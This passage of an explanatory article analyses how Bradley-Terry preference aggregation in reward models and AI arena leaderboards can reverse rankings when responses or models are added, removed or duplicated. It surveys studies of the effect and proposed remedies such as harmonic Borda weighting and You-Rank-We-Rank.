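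Xu and colleagues derive a general condition. Let $\zeta$ be the share of popular responses among those the language model writes, and let $k$ be the length of the list. Among lists that contain both kinds, the average share of popular responses is

$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^k}{1-\zeta^k-(1-\zeta)^k}.$$

The reward model gets the order wrong if the popular kind wins a smaller share of the votes than $F$. For pairs, $F$ is always one half, so the reward model ranks the kind that most people prefer higher. In the simulation, 80% of the responses are of the popular kind, which makes $F$ 66% for lists of four. The reward model therefore ranks the popular kind lower even when it wins 60% of the votes, and the language model trained with this reward model writes almost only the less popular kind. This failure is more likely when the language model already tends to write what most people want,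 because it produces more popular responses, which split the vote among themselves.

The same failure affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Xu and colleagues confirmed the effect with actual texts. Their prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. They also used GPT-4 to simulate annotators who preferred the detailed answer 70% of the time and the brief one 30% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs chose the preferred response in about 70% of the test cases. Another, trained on 800 lists of one brief answer and three detailed ones, chose it less than half the time. The three detailed answers had split 70% of the votes, so each got about 23%, less than the brief answer's 30%. Like the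 Paris study, this one used a single prompt and simulated annotators.

Xu and colleagues mention a possible remedy, turning each choice from a list into several pairwise choices, but warn that it may have other flaws. The simplest version counts the chosen response as beating each of the others, which doesn't help in the example with three responses. Out of 100 annotators, 40 choose the less popular response, giving it 80 wins over the two popular ones. The other 60 each choose one of the popular responses, giving those two only 60 wins over the less popular one. If the annotators ranked the whole list, the popular responses would win by 120 to 80.

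Two other training methods can fail even with pairs, because they use the language model's own probabilities as rewards. One of them, inclusive learning, aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer the first kind of response, it makes each response of that kind 1.5 times as likely as each response of the second kind. But if there are 10 ways to write the first kind and $n$ ways to write the second, the first kind's total probability is

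$$\frac{15}{15+n}.$$

This is the desired 60% when $n$ is 10, but only 13% when $n$ is 100. Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long answers, since there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

### When responses share parameters

The link between rewards and average win rates assumes that the fit can give every response its own score. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so it can score responses that were not in its training data, but comparisons of some responses also affect the scores of others.

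Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit, like many similar methods, can then rank two responses against the wishes of every annotator. Their proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each, where $\varepsilon$ is a very small number. Here is a version with specific numbers:

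| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| Copy of a | 2 − ε | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| Copy of b | 1 − ε | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of c | −ε | ε/2 |

A majority of 60% gives feature 1 a weight of 1 and feature 2 a weight of 4, so it ranks a and its copy first, then b and its copy, then c and its copy. The other 40% use weights of −1 and 0, which puts the three pairs in the opposite order. Both sides prefer the copy of c to c, the majority because the copy scores higher on feature 2 and the minority because it scores lower on feature 1.

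The fit depends mostly on the comparisons between the three groups. When the copies are very close to the originals, the fitted weights are about 0.27 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2. The copy of c then gets a slightly lower reward than c, although everyone prefers the copy. A fit to data containing only c and its copy would rank them correctly, so adding the other four responses reverses their ranking.

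Average win rates can't explain this reversal. The copy does as well as c against the other four responses and always beats c, so its average is higher. A Bradley-Terry fit with a separate score for each response would therefore rank the copy first.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Their setting corresponds to training only the final layer of a language model while its internal features stay fixed, but in practice developers often train the whole network. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer types of reward model, so the problem is not limited to weighted sums.

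As an alternative, Ge and colleagues propose a rule that counts how many others each response beats by majority vote. It ranks first the response with the most wins among those that some choice of weights can rank first, then fills each later place the same way. It never contradicts a unanimous preference. In the example with x, y and z, counting majority wins would keep x ahead of y. But these counts also depend on which items are compared. Romance, art and food each beat one of the other two topics, so they tie. Adding restaurants gives art a second win and puts it first.

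Some developers unintentionally rank responses by how many pairwise majority votes each one wins. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward model. A model fitted to these labels produces this ranking if it can score each response separately.

### Evidence from real preferences

There is little evidence about how often any of this happens with real annotators. The experiments with Paris, Oppenheimer and the options R, B and G all used simulated preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses both real and synthetic preference data. Its method for fitting a weighted sum of features violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the Bradley-Terry fit does. This result supports Ge and colleagues' concern about shared parameters, but it does not test whether adding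 near-copies changes the ranking.

More recent theory has moved towards settings where the distance between responses matters. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) takes this approach and notes that most earlier research on alignment and voting ignores such distances. Defining near-copies requires these distances, but the distances alone don't show how many near-copies real datasets contain or how much annotators disagree about the alternatives.

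A direct test would need a dataset with several responses to each prompt. Researchers could remove a cluster of similar responses, retrain the reward model and count how many of the remaining pairs change order. They would also have to retrain it on the full data with different random seeds, since some pairs with close scores would swap even without the removal.

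## What happens to arena rankings when models enter or leave

Removing items and refitting is much easier with an arena than with a reward model, because an arena gives each AI model only one score. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues did this in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), using more than 100,000 public votes on 55 models, and found that one model's presence often changes the order of others. The votes came from Arena, so how far this finding applies to current leaderboards depends partly on how Arena now calculates its rankings.

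### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later known as LMArena. It now reports more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the user casts it before seeing the models' names. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes and then rescales the scores to look like chess ratings, a step it describes as purely cosmetic.

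Arena also adjusts for style, because users may prefer an answer for its length or formatting rather than its content. The adjustment adds features of the two answers to the model. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the features of the answers from models i and j, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j+\beta\,(x_i-x_j))}},$$

and the fit estimates $\beta$ along with the scores. A model's score then reflects how it would do against opponents that write in the same style. The adjustment doesn't suit every kind of question. In August 2025 Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard, because style affected those votes differently.

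Arena has since added other corrections. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles between two, and in May it started counting those votes. It found that users favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. The fit for several leaderboards now includes a term for each bias.

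Such terms help only with effects that are the same for all voters. In the earlier example, A writes short answers, B and C write long ones, and 55% of voters prefer short answers. A term for length would shift A's log-odds against B and against C by the same amount. The model would still imply that B and C are equally strong, although B beats C 80% of the time, so the misfit that causes the reversal would remain.

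Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page updated in April 2026, explains how Arena pairs models for battles. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena may show new and leading models more often. At least one model in every battle is public, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join a leaderboard.

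An uneven schedule can change a Bradley-Terry ranking, as the example with A, B and C showed. Arena corrects for this by reweighting the votes, which it says keeps the scores "unbiased" however it chooses the pairs. If the weights make every pair count equally, showing C more often no longer affects the order of A and B. Reweighting can correct how much each opponent counts, but it can't determine which opponents should be included, so adding C to the list still moves the lead from A to B.

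### When a model retires

Arena also stops showing some models in battles. Under its policy, it may do this when a model is no longer publicly available, when a newer version exists, or when several developers offer cheaper models with better Arena scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) objected that Arena had retired many models without notifying their developers, and argued that the retirements made the rankings less reliable. They also criticised uneven sampling, which gave some developers more data than others.

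LMArena published a response, and Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of these problems as debated. Arena's current policy partly addresses both complaints. Arena promises a public list of all models retired from battles, and it reweights to deal with uneven sampling. The list doesn't remove the effect of retirements on the scores.

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, retiring an AI model only reduces the ranking's precision somewhat, as long as the remaining votes still link all the models. If the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified, retirement can reverse a ranking. Suppose A, B and C have met 1,000 times in each pairing, with the same win rates as before, so B leads. C then retires, but its old votes still count, and A keeps winning 55% of its new meetings with B. Without reweighting, A overtakes B after another 1,500 votes, although no voter's preferences have changed. If every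 pair counts equally, B stays ahead for as long as C's old votes remain in the fit, and A takes the lead if Arena deletes them.

The timing of a retirement can affect the rankings even with reweighting. Suppose C retires just before B arrives, so the two never meet. The fit can then match all the remaining results exactly, and A ranks above B. If C had stayed long enough to meet B, B would have ranked first. No weighting can correct this, because there are no votes between B and C to weight. The AHP's ideal mode had a similar problem when it kept the old best scores.

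### Taking a model or a family out

To measure such effects in real votes, Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models. They ranked the remaining models twice, once from a fit to all the votes and once from a fit without the votes involving that family, and compared each model's place in the two rankings. This excludes displacement, because neither ranking includes the removed family.

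For each model, Fleisig and colleagues looked for the model families whose presence raised and lowered its rank the most. These families moved models by one to four places in either direction. The Claude family had the largest effect, lowering 12 models and raising 10 by more than any other family did. Fleisig and colleagues attribute this to the number of votes on the strongest Claude model, which appeared in 14,000 battles, compared with 10,000 for the next most frequent model.

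For 42% of models, the presence of one other model was also enough to raise them by at least one place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the strongest effect, raising six models by one to three places.

Some of this movement would occur even if the Bradley-Terry model were correct, because deleting votes always changes the estimates slightly. For comparison, Fleisig and colleagues also removed the same number of votes at random. For 38% of models, adding or removing a single model had a larger effect than any of the random deletions. Among model families, the gains from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command-R models were larger than random deletions could produce.

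Each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14,000 battles involved only one other model, so removing them takes away about 7.5% of the other models' appearances. Removing 14,000 random votes out of 100,000 takes away about 14%, which should disturb the other models' scores more and makes this comparison strict. But it is also lenient, because the researchers ran only five random trials for each removed model, while each target had 54 possible helpers. Some helpers would beat five random trials by luck. The results are good evidence that rankings depend on which other models are listed, but the 38% figure is too rough to show how often misspecification is the cause.

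### Why relatives can help each other

Several models ranked higher when other models from their family were included. Including the other Gemma models raised gemma-2-9b-it-simpo by two places, and including the other Claude models raised Claude 3 Sonnet by two.

One possible explanation is that related models have similar strengths and weaknesses. Suppose that B and C come from the same family, which is good at coding and bad at writing, and that B is slightly better than C at both. A is an unrelated model, and half of the prompts are of each kind:

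| | Coding | Writing | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 12% | 92% | 52% |
| A beats C | 27% | 97% | 62% |
| B beats C | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The Bradley-Terry model fits the results for each kind of prompt exactly, but not the combined results. A ranks above B when only those two are compared. When C is added and all pairs are compared equally often, B's average win rate is 60% and A's is 57%, so B ranks above A.

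B beats its weaker relative fairly reliably on every prompt, whereas A's results against C depend on the subject, so their average is closer to 50%. A stronger relative would hurt B for the same reason, because B would lose to it on most prompts of either kind. A model's relatives can therefore raise or lower its ranking, depending on where it stands among them. I made up these numbers, and Fleisig and colleagues did not test this explanation. But they do report that win rates vary widely between languages and kinds of task, which must be true for the explanation to work.

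The example also suggests a partial remedy, which is to rank models separately for coding and writing. B would then rank above A in coding and below A in writing, whether or not C is present. Arena already publishes rankings for many subjects and occupations, but each has fewer votes than the overall ranking, so its scores are less certain.

### A second study of removed models

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, removed the most influential model from several sets of votes. They chose the model by estimating how much its removal would change the ranking, then refitted the scores without it:

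| Data | Share of votes removed | Models or teams that moved | Largest move | Changes in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places | 5 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places | 4 |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places | 4 |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places | 0 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 30.3% | 0 | none | 0 |
| NBA basketball | 0.5% | 27 | 13 places | 6 |

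Removing one model from Chatbot Arena's human votes, which covered 64 models, changed the ranks of almost half of the others. But most of the changes must have been small. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) fell by only 0.03, so about 1.5% of the pairs swapped order.

MT-Bench looks much more stable, but it has only six models, and their scores are further apart. Its questions and expert judges may also produce clearer results. The basketball result is more surprising, since the removed team had played only 0.5% of the games. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that the best predictor of a model or team's influence was how well connected it was to the rest. The data cover all seasons of the league, so perhaps the removed team linked teams that rarely played each other. In an arena, a long-lived AI model could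 similarly link retired models to newer ones that arrived after they left.

This test doesn't compare the results with random deletions of the same size, so it can't separate the effects of misspecification from those of lost information. It does show what an arena operator would see after deleting a model and all its votes.

### Adding ten copies

Fleisig and colleagues also tested what happens when models enter. For each of the 55 models, they searched for another model whose copies would raise its rank most, then added up to ten copies with the same results as the original. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, although gains of one to seven were more typical and the average was 2.74.

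Adding copies of a model raises a target model in the ranking if the target does better against the copied model than its close rivals do. Because Bradley-Terry scores are linked to average win rates, each copy makes that advantage count again. The gains also depended on how crowded the ranking was. In a regression, the two most important factors were the number of models up to 50 points above the target and the gap to the model one place higher.

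I suspect the largest gains are exaggerated, because the copies reproduce luck as well as strength. With about 100,000 votes spread over 1,485 pairs, an average pair has only 67 votes, so chance typically shifts its win rate by about six percentage points. The search tends to pick pairs in which the target was lucky, and adding ten copies multiplies that luck. A real newcomer would collect new votes, and its results would probably be less favourable to the target.

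The dataset is also smaller and older than the data behind Arena's live text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes. Its models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ten copies would also be a smaller share of the roughly 300 models on Arena. Fleisig and colleagues consider the results more relevant to specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, which have about as many votes as their dataset.

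More votes wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Fleisig and colleagues varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, and the effect of ten copies didn't shrink. If anything, it grew slightly. But they made the larger datasets by resampling the same votes, which repeats any lucky results instead of averaging them out, so the experiment can't show how large the gains would be with five million independent votes. In theory, more independent votes would shrink the part of the gains due to luck but not the part due to misspecification.

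### Giving more weight to wins by strong models

An arena could refuse to accept many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues also propose scoring models with a method from elections, the harmonic version of the Borda count. It gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, so adding candidates near the bottom of a voter's list has little effect. Two Pacific island countries offer a rough comparison, since Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count for some elections and Nauru uses the harmonic version. Political scientists have found attempts to exploit both systems by nominating extra candidates, but these seem to work far less well in Nauru.

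Arena voters don't rank all the models, so the researchers use an overall ranking instead. They order the models by how many others each one beats head to head. The model in place $r$ gets the weight

$$w=(1-\beta)+\frac{\beta}{r},$$

where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the adjustment. They weight the wins accordingly, so that wins by highly placed models count for more, and then fit the Bradley-Terry model as usual. The following results are for ten copies of the most helpful model:

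| $\beta$ | Average gain | Largest gain | Pairs in a different order from the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 places | 15 places | 0% |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 2.63 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 7.4% |

(The last column converts the values of Kendall's τ that Fleisig and colleagues report.)

They prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average. 0.5 looks at least as good to me, because it lowers the largest gain, slightly lowers the average, and changes half as many pairs in the original ranking.

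The mechanism helps explain why full harmonic weighting does worse. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is correct and i beats j at odds of $v_i$ to $v_j$. If each win by i counts $w_i$ times and each win by j counts $w_j$ times, the odds become $w_iv_i$ to $w_jv_j$. These odds are still consistent with a Bradley-Terry model, so fitting one multiplies each model's strength by its weight. At $\beta=0.75$, the first model gains about 80 Elo points on the second, while the tenth gains only about 4 on the eleventh.

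The weighted scores therefore differ from actual win rates and move towards the ranking that set the weights. That ranking also depends on which models are compared. Adding ten copies of C gives ten extra wins to every model that beats C head to head, even one that gets only 51% of the votes, and none to a model that gets 49%. This probably explains why the average gain rises to 4.39 places when $\beta$ is 1. The method limits some extreme cases, but the order of two models can still depend on which others are included.

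### How a few points become several places

Places exaggerate small differences when many models have similar scores. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the open-source code behind the leaderboards, gives a sample ranking from votes released in July 2025. The leader is 26 points ahead of the second model, but the models in fourth to eighth place are all within about 8 points:

| Place | Model | Score |
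|---|---|---|
| 4 | o3 | 1079.4 |
| 5 | ChatGPT-4o | 1078.1 |
| 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (May) | 1074.8 |
| 7 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1074.5 |
| 8 | Grok 3 preview | 1071.3 |

A gain of nine points would move the eighth model up to fourth place, but a gain of 20 would leave the second model in second place. The 95% confidence intervals for these five scores extend about 7 to 10 points either way, so their order is uncertain. A model with a five-point lead would win less than 51% of the time, an advantage few users would notice.

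In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the smallest group whose removal would change the leader. They found that removing two votes was enough. In both votes, a leading version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model.

Removing one vote changes the gap between two models by roughly

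$$-(y-p)\,\ell,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the first model named in that vote won and 0 if it lost, $p$ is its fitted chance of winning, and $\ell$ measures how strongly results for that pairing affect the gap. Consider a model with 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose scores are fixed. Removing one extra loss in a match that it had a 90% chance of winning would raise its score by only about 0.3 Elo points. Two votes can therefore change the leader only if the top two models are almost level.

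After removing the runner-up and all its votes, Huang and colleagues had to drop 38 of the remaining votes to change the leader, compared with 63 after removing the second- to fifth-ranked models. The leader's position was safer against more distant rivals. Models were also very close near other cut-offs, and dropping a single vote changed which models were in the top ten.

These are worst cases. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the votes at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they dropped 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. The fragility is not unique to AI models, since removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed which NBA team ranked first.

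Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to adding votes and reversing their results. On the same Chatbot Arena votes, they changed the leader by reversing three votes, dropping five or adding nine. Huang and colleagues had needed to drop only two, so the figures from such searches are upper limits on the smallest number of votes needed. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to move ahead by more than the margin of uncertainty. This took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

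Dropping votes leaves all the models on the list, unlike removing a model. But because the margins are narrow, small changes of either kind can move several models. In Fleisig and colleagues' results, a move of four places in a crowded part of the ranking may reflect a change of less than ten points, whereas the reversal in the example with A, B and C involved a change of about 70.

When Huang and colleagues made two models swap ranks by dropping a few votes, every dropped vote involved at least one of those two models. Removing a whole model can have a larger effect because it takes away the votes that each of the two had received against it.

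### How well one score per model fits the votes

Rank reversals can persist with unlimited votes only if the statistical model behind the rankings is misspecified. The most useful evidence would therefore compare the fitted win rates with the actual ones for every pair of AI models, but the available tests are less direct.

Daynauth and colleagues, who had found that Bradley-Terry often contradicts direct majorities, tested how well it predicts votes compared with Elo and Glicko, a method that also tracks how certain each rating is. They fitted each method to three-quarters of the votes and scored its predictions on the rest using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With the uneven Chatbot Arena schedule, Bradley-Terry scored 0.82, Elo 0.90 and Glicko 0.88. With the balanced schedule, all three scored 0.87 or 0.88.

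Daynauth and colleagues attribute the gap to models with very lopsided records. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. They conclude that Bradley-Terry overestimated its strength, although its confidence interval was only about two points either way.

*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), a University of Michigan article about the same study, makes the stronger claim that Bradley-Terry can be accurate only when comparisons are spread evenly across the models. It also reports that Glicko tends to give the most consistent results, but this depends on how consistency is measured. Glicko ranked only 57% of the triples in the arena data in the order of their direct majorities, while Bradley-Terry did so for 77%.

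Daynauth and colleagues applied Kendall's test, which counts cycles to check how consistent a set of comparisons is, and found no statistically significant inconsistency in either dataset. But the test can't rule out reversals that occur without a cycle, like the one in the example with two related models.

These votes are also old, and there seems to be no comparable published test for the models of 2026. A single score might describe newer models better if they have become good at the same things, or worse if developers specialise. Either way, the differences between leading models may be small enough that even slight misspecification would change their order.

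In July 2026 Arena introduced another kind of ranking, AutoEvals, which uses reward models based on millions of Arena users' preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. If AutoEvals averages the rewards for each model's answers, adding a new model could reorder the existing models only if the new model's answers entered the reward model's training data.

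## Noise, multiple entries and the best of several tries

Even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, so that every AI model has one true score and the chance of winning each vote depends only on those scores, an arena's ranking still depends partly on luck when the number of votes is limited. A developer can exploit that luck by entering the same model more than once. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse this case, in which unlimited votes would reveal the one correct ranking, in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. Earlier proofs that copies distort a Bradley-Terry ranking, such as the one by Procaccia and colleagues for reward models, relied on voters with different tastes.

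### Two effects of a copy

A copy of a model collects its own votes and gets its own score, so the developer can cite whichever entry scores higher. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. The copy also plays against all the other models, which changes their fitted scores. This "new competitor" effect can help or hurt the developer.

The extra draw can be very valuable when models are equally strong. If $n$ developers each enter one such model, each has a $1/n$ chance of coming first. If one of them enters $k$ copies, the chance that one of those copies comes first is

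$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}.$$

With ten developers, this is 10% for one entry, 18% for two, 36% for five and 53% for ten.

Similar reasoning gives the number of places gained. An equally strong rival ranks above all $k$ copies with probability $1/(k+1)$, because each of these $k+1$ entries is equally likely to rank highest. With 42 such rivals, the average finish is 22nd for a single entry, 15th for the better of two copies, and between 11th and 12th for the best of three.

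The new-competitor effect is usually smaller. In an arena with 300 equally strong models and 100 votes on each pair, the total wins of two models, A and B, typically differ by about 122 by chance. A newcomer adds 100 votes on its matchup with each of them, which typically changes that difference by about seven. The newcomer therefore reverses the order of A and B only about 2% of the time.

Hays and colleagues prove that a newcomer changes any model's chance of winning by at most the sum of two terms. For a given number of models, the first term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. The second is proportional to one over the square root of the number of models, like the ratio of 7 to 122 in the example.

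### When a copy pays

Besides leading the overall ranking, developers may want to have the best open-weight model or the best model below a certain price. Hays and colleagues prove that a developer benefits from entering another copy of a model if the model has a real chance of coming first on leaderboards that matter to the developer, and there is also a real chance that none of the developer's models will come first. The arena must also have enough models and enough votes per pair to keep the new-competitor effect small.

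One step of the proof by Hays and colleagues overstates the gain from adding a copy. They argue that the probability of both copies beating every rival is at most the product of their separate probabilities of doing so. But suppose there are only two equally strong models, and one developer adds a copy of its model. Both copies then beat the rival 1/3 of the time, not 1/4, because a rival with a low score tends to fall behind both. The developer's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas independence would give 3/4. The conclusion should still hold, because each copy's score also has its own noise.

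### Simulated copies on Arena

To estimate the gain in practice, Hays and colleagues treated the scores on six of Arena's largest leaderboards on January 1, 2026, as the true scores. For each model, they added one to five copies, drew random votes for every pair from the Bradley-Terry formula, and fitted the scores again. Each pair received the leaderboard's average number of votes. They then compared the best copy's rank with the model's rank without copies.

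Adding one copy raised some models by seven or more places. The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and conversations with several turns, which had 30 or fewer votes per pair, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Further copies also helped, but each helped a little less than the one before. Models at the very top and bottom gained almost nothing, partly because fewer models have similar scores there.

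A rough calculation shows how the gain depends on the number of votes. For 300 equally strong models, the table gives the typical error in a score and the average amount by which the best copy's score exceeds the true one, in Elo points:

| Votes per pair | Typical error | Best of two copies | Best of six copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | +3.6 | +8.0 |
| 30 | 3.7 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | +1.1 | +2.5 |

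These advantages are small, but they can move a model up several places where scores are close. Noise in the published scores spreads them out, so the true scores are probably closer together and the simulation may understate the gains.

The simulation measures the best place among a developer's copies, which can improve without any rank reversal. If A and B are equally strong and A's developer adds a copy of A, the original A still ranks above B half the time. At least one of the developer's two entries ranks above B two-thirds of the time, because the developer now has two chances to beat B. Only the new-competitor effect can reverse the order of A and B themselves. Fleisig and colleagues, by contrast, followed a fixed model while adding copies of other models.

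*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of this on the real platform in March 2025. Aya-Vision-8B, a model that handles text and images, was entered twice without disclosing that the entries were identical. One ranked several places above the other. Arena replied that scores such as 1069 and 1054, with margins of roughly 20 to 27 points, differ by no more than the expected noise. That is true, but a developer with two entries benefits from this noise.

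Arena also pointed out that fresh votes remove the advantage of choosing the luckiest model in private tests. They don't fully remove the advantage of having several public copies, because the developer can keep pointing to whichever copy is currently ahead.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models, and the arena fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual. If a model scores higher than one that its developer ranked above it, the arena lowers its score to match. The arena then sorts all the models by these corrected scores. Suppose a developer ranks its models P, Q, R:

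| | Fitted score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1080 | 1080 |
| Q | 1095 | 1080 |
| R | 1060 | 1060 |

A rival with a score of 1090 would have ranked below Q, but now ranks above all three.

If P and Q are copies, their developer had to decide in advance which to put first. P, in first place, keeps its fitted score and Q can't exceed it. The developer's best score is therefore always P's, which is a single draw, as if Q had never entered. The arena doesn't need to detect copies, which would be difficult because it can't inspect closed models and developers could disguise copies with small changes.

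Using the lower score is essential. A similar method for peer review, which the machine learning conference ICML has tried, averages scores that contradict an author's ranking. With two copies, averaging would leave the developer half of the gain, because the developer would keep P's score when P was luckier and get the average of the two scores when Q was.

You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't remove the new-competitor effect. In the simulation, the gain from a copy averaged about zero, but some models still rose by up to about two places.

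If developers rank their models correctly, the method also makes the leaderboard more accurate. Hays and colleagues prove that it cannot increase the largest error in any score. In the simulations, it often put dozens more pairs of models in the true order. This benefit disappeared when the developers' information was so noisy that it put about as many pairs in the wrong order as there were models. For 300 models, that is less than 1% of all pairs, so developers need to know the order of their own models fairly well.

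Developers may also have reasons to misreport how they rank their own models. Suppose a developer has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one, and wants to lead the open-weight leaderboard. If it ranks the closed model first, an unluckily low score for that model can lower the open model's score. Ranking the open model first avoids this risk. Hays and colleagues show that correcting the scores separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but the same two models may then appear in different orders on different leaderboards.

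The correction can itself cause rank reversals. If P leaves the list above and the fitted scores stay the same, Q returns to 1095 and overtakes the rival with 1090.

A developer may also mistakenly rank a weak model above a strong one, which keeps the strong one's score too low no matter how many votes it receives. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a version that corrects scores only when their confidence intervals overlap. With enough votes, the intervals of models with different true scores stop overlapping, and the developer's ranking no longer affects their scores. The intervals of exact copies should continue to overlap, so the protection against copying remains.

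The method also assumes that developers submit all their models before voting starts. On a live leaderboard, a developer could see how one copy of a model scores, enter another, rank the new one first, and repeat until a copy scores well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem for future work. The problem matters in practice because Arena added models on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026.

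### Confidence intervals and ties

Another approach is to treat models as tied when the votes can't separate them. In November 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, began showing a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. Arena defines the best rank in the spread as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of the model's interval. Two models are tied if their spreads overlap.

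A copy that scores higher by luck will usually tie with the other copy and with close rivals, so reporting ties makes submitting copies less useful. But developers can still advertise a model's single rank instead of its range of plausible ranks.

The order of two scores can be clear even when their intervals overlap. If two independent scores each have a margin of 10 points, the margin for their difference is about 14, so a gap of 16 points is clear even though the intervals overlap. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the interval for the difference and calls the order "statistically unresolved" only if that interval contains zero.

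Ordinary confidence intervals also don't account for choosing the best of several copies. A 95% interval for one model lies entirely above the true score about 2.5% of the time. With six copies, the chance that at least one interval lies entirely above the true score is about 14%.

Checking a leaderboard repeatedly creates a similar problem. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a benchmark with six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times as they came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false ranking result in 30% to 51% of runs. Khosravi and Huo's own intervals remain valid however often people check, but they apply only to benchmark scores, not to votes between pairs.

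### Does the effect fade as votes accumulate?

More votes can show whether a change in a ranking comes from noise or from misspecification. The advantage in points of the best of several copies halves when the number of votes quadruples. The effect of misspecification doesn't shrink with more votes, so B would keep its 36-point lead over A in the earlier example, where A beats both B and C more often than not.

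The additional votes have to be new, unlike those that Fleisig and colleagues resampled. It is also better to measure the effect in points than in places. If models are exactly equal, more votes shrink the gaps between their scores towards zero, but their order stays random. Even after a million votes, one of $k$ copies of a model still finishes ahead of the $n-1$ other models with probability $k/(k+n-1)$.

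An operator who can't wait for new votes can hold out some of the existing ones for testing. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model to some of the comparisons and tests its predictions on the rest. If the model predicts the held-out comparisons worse than each pair's own win rate does, this is evidence of misspecification. Passing the test means less when pairs have few votes, because their win rates are then poor predictors too.

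*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether random noise around a single ranking can explain the inconsistencies in language models' choices, and rejects that explanation in nearly all cases. The result matters for rankings that use AI judges, but it doesn't show that human votes are inconsistent in the same way.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) simulates both kinds of error using a statistical model fitted to 2024 Arena votes. In that model, a score gap between two versions of the same AI model counts for 1.37 times as much as the Bradley-Terry formula implies. This fits the earlier suggestion that AI models beat their weaker relatives unusually often.

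The simulation estimates how often a new version beats the old one, either from the new version's votes against unrelated models or from direct votes between the two. The errors are in percentage points:

| Votes | Total error, unrelated opponents | Due to misspecification | Due to noise | Total error, direct votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | about 2.5 | about 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | about 2.5 | about 3.0 | 2.8 |
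| 1,000 | 3.0 | about 2.5 | about 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | about 2.5 | about 0.9 | 0.9 |

(The noise column follows from the two before it, because the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total.)

With votes against unrelated models, the noise shrinks as expected, but the error from misspecification stays the same. Direct votes avoid that error, so 300 of them are about as informative as 3,000 votes against unrelated models.

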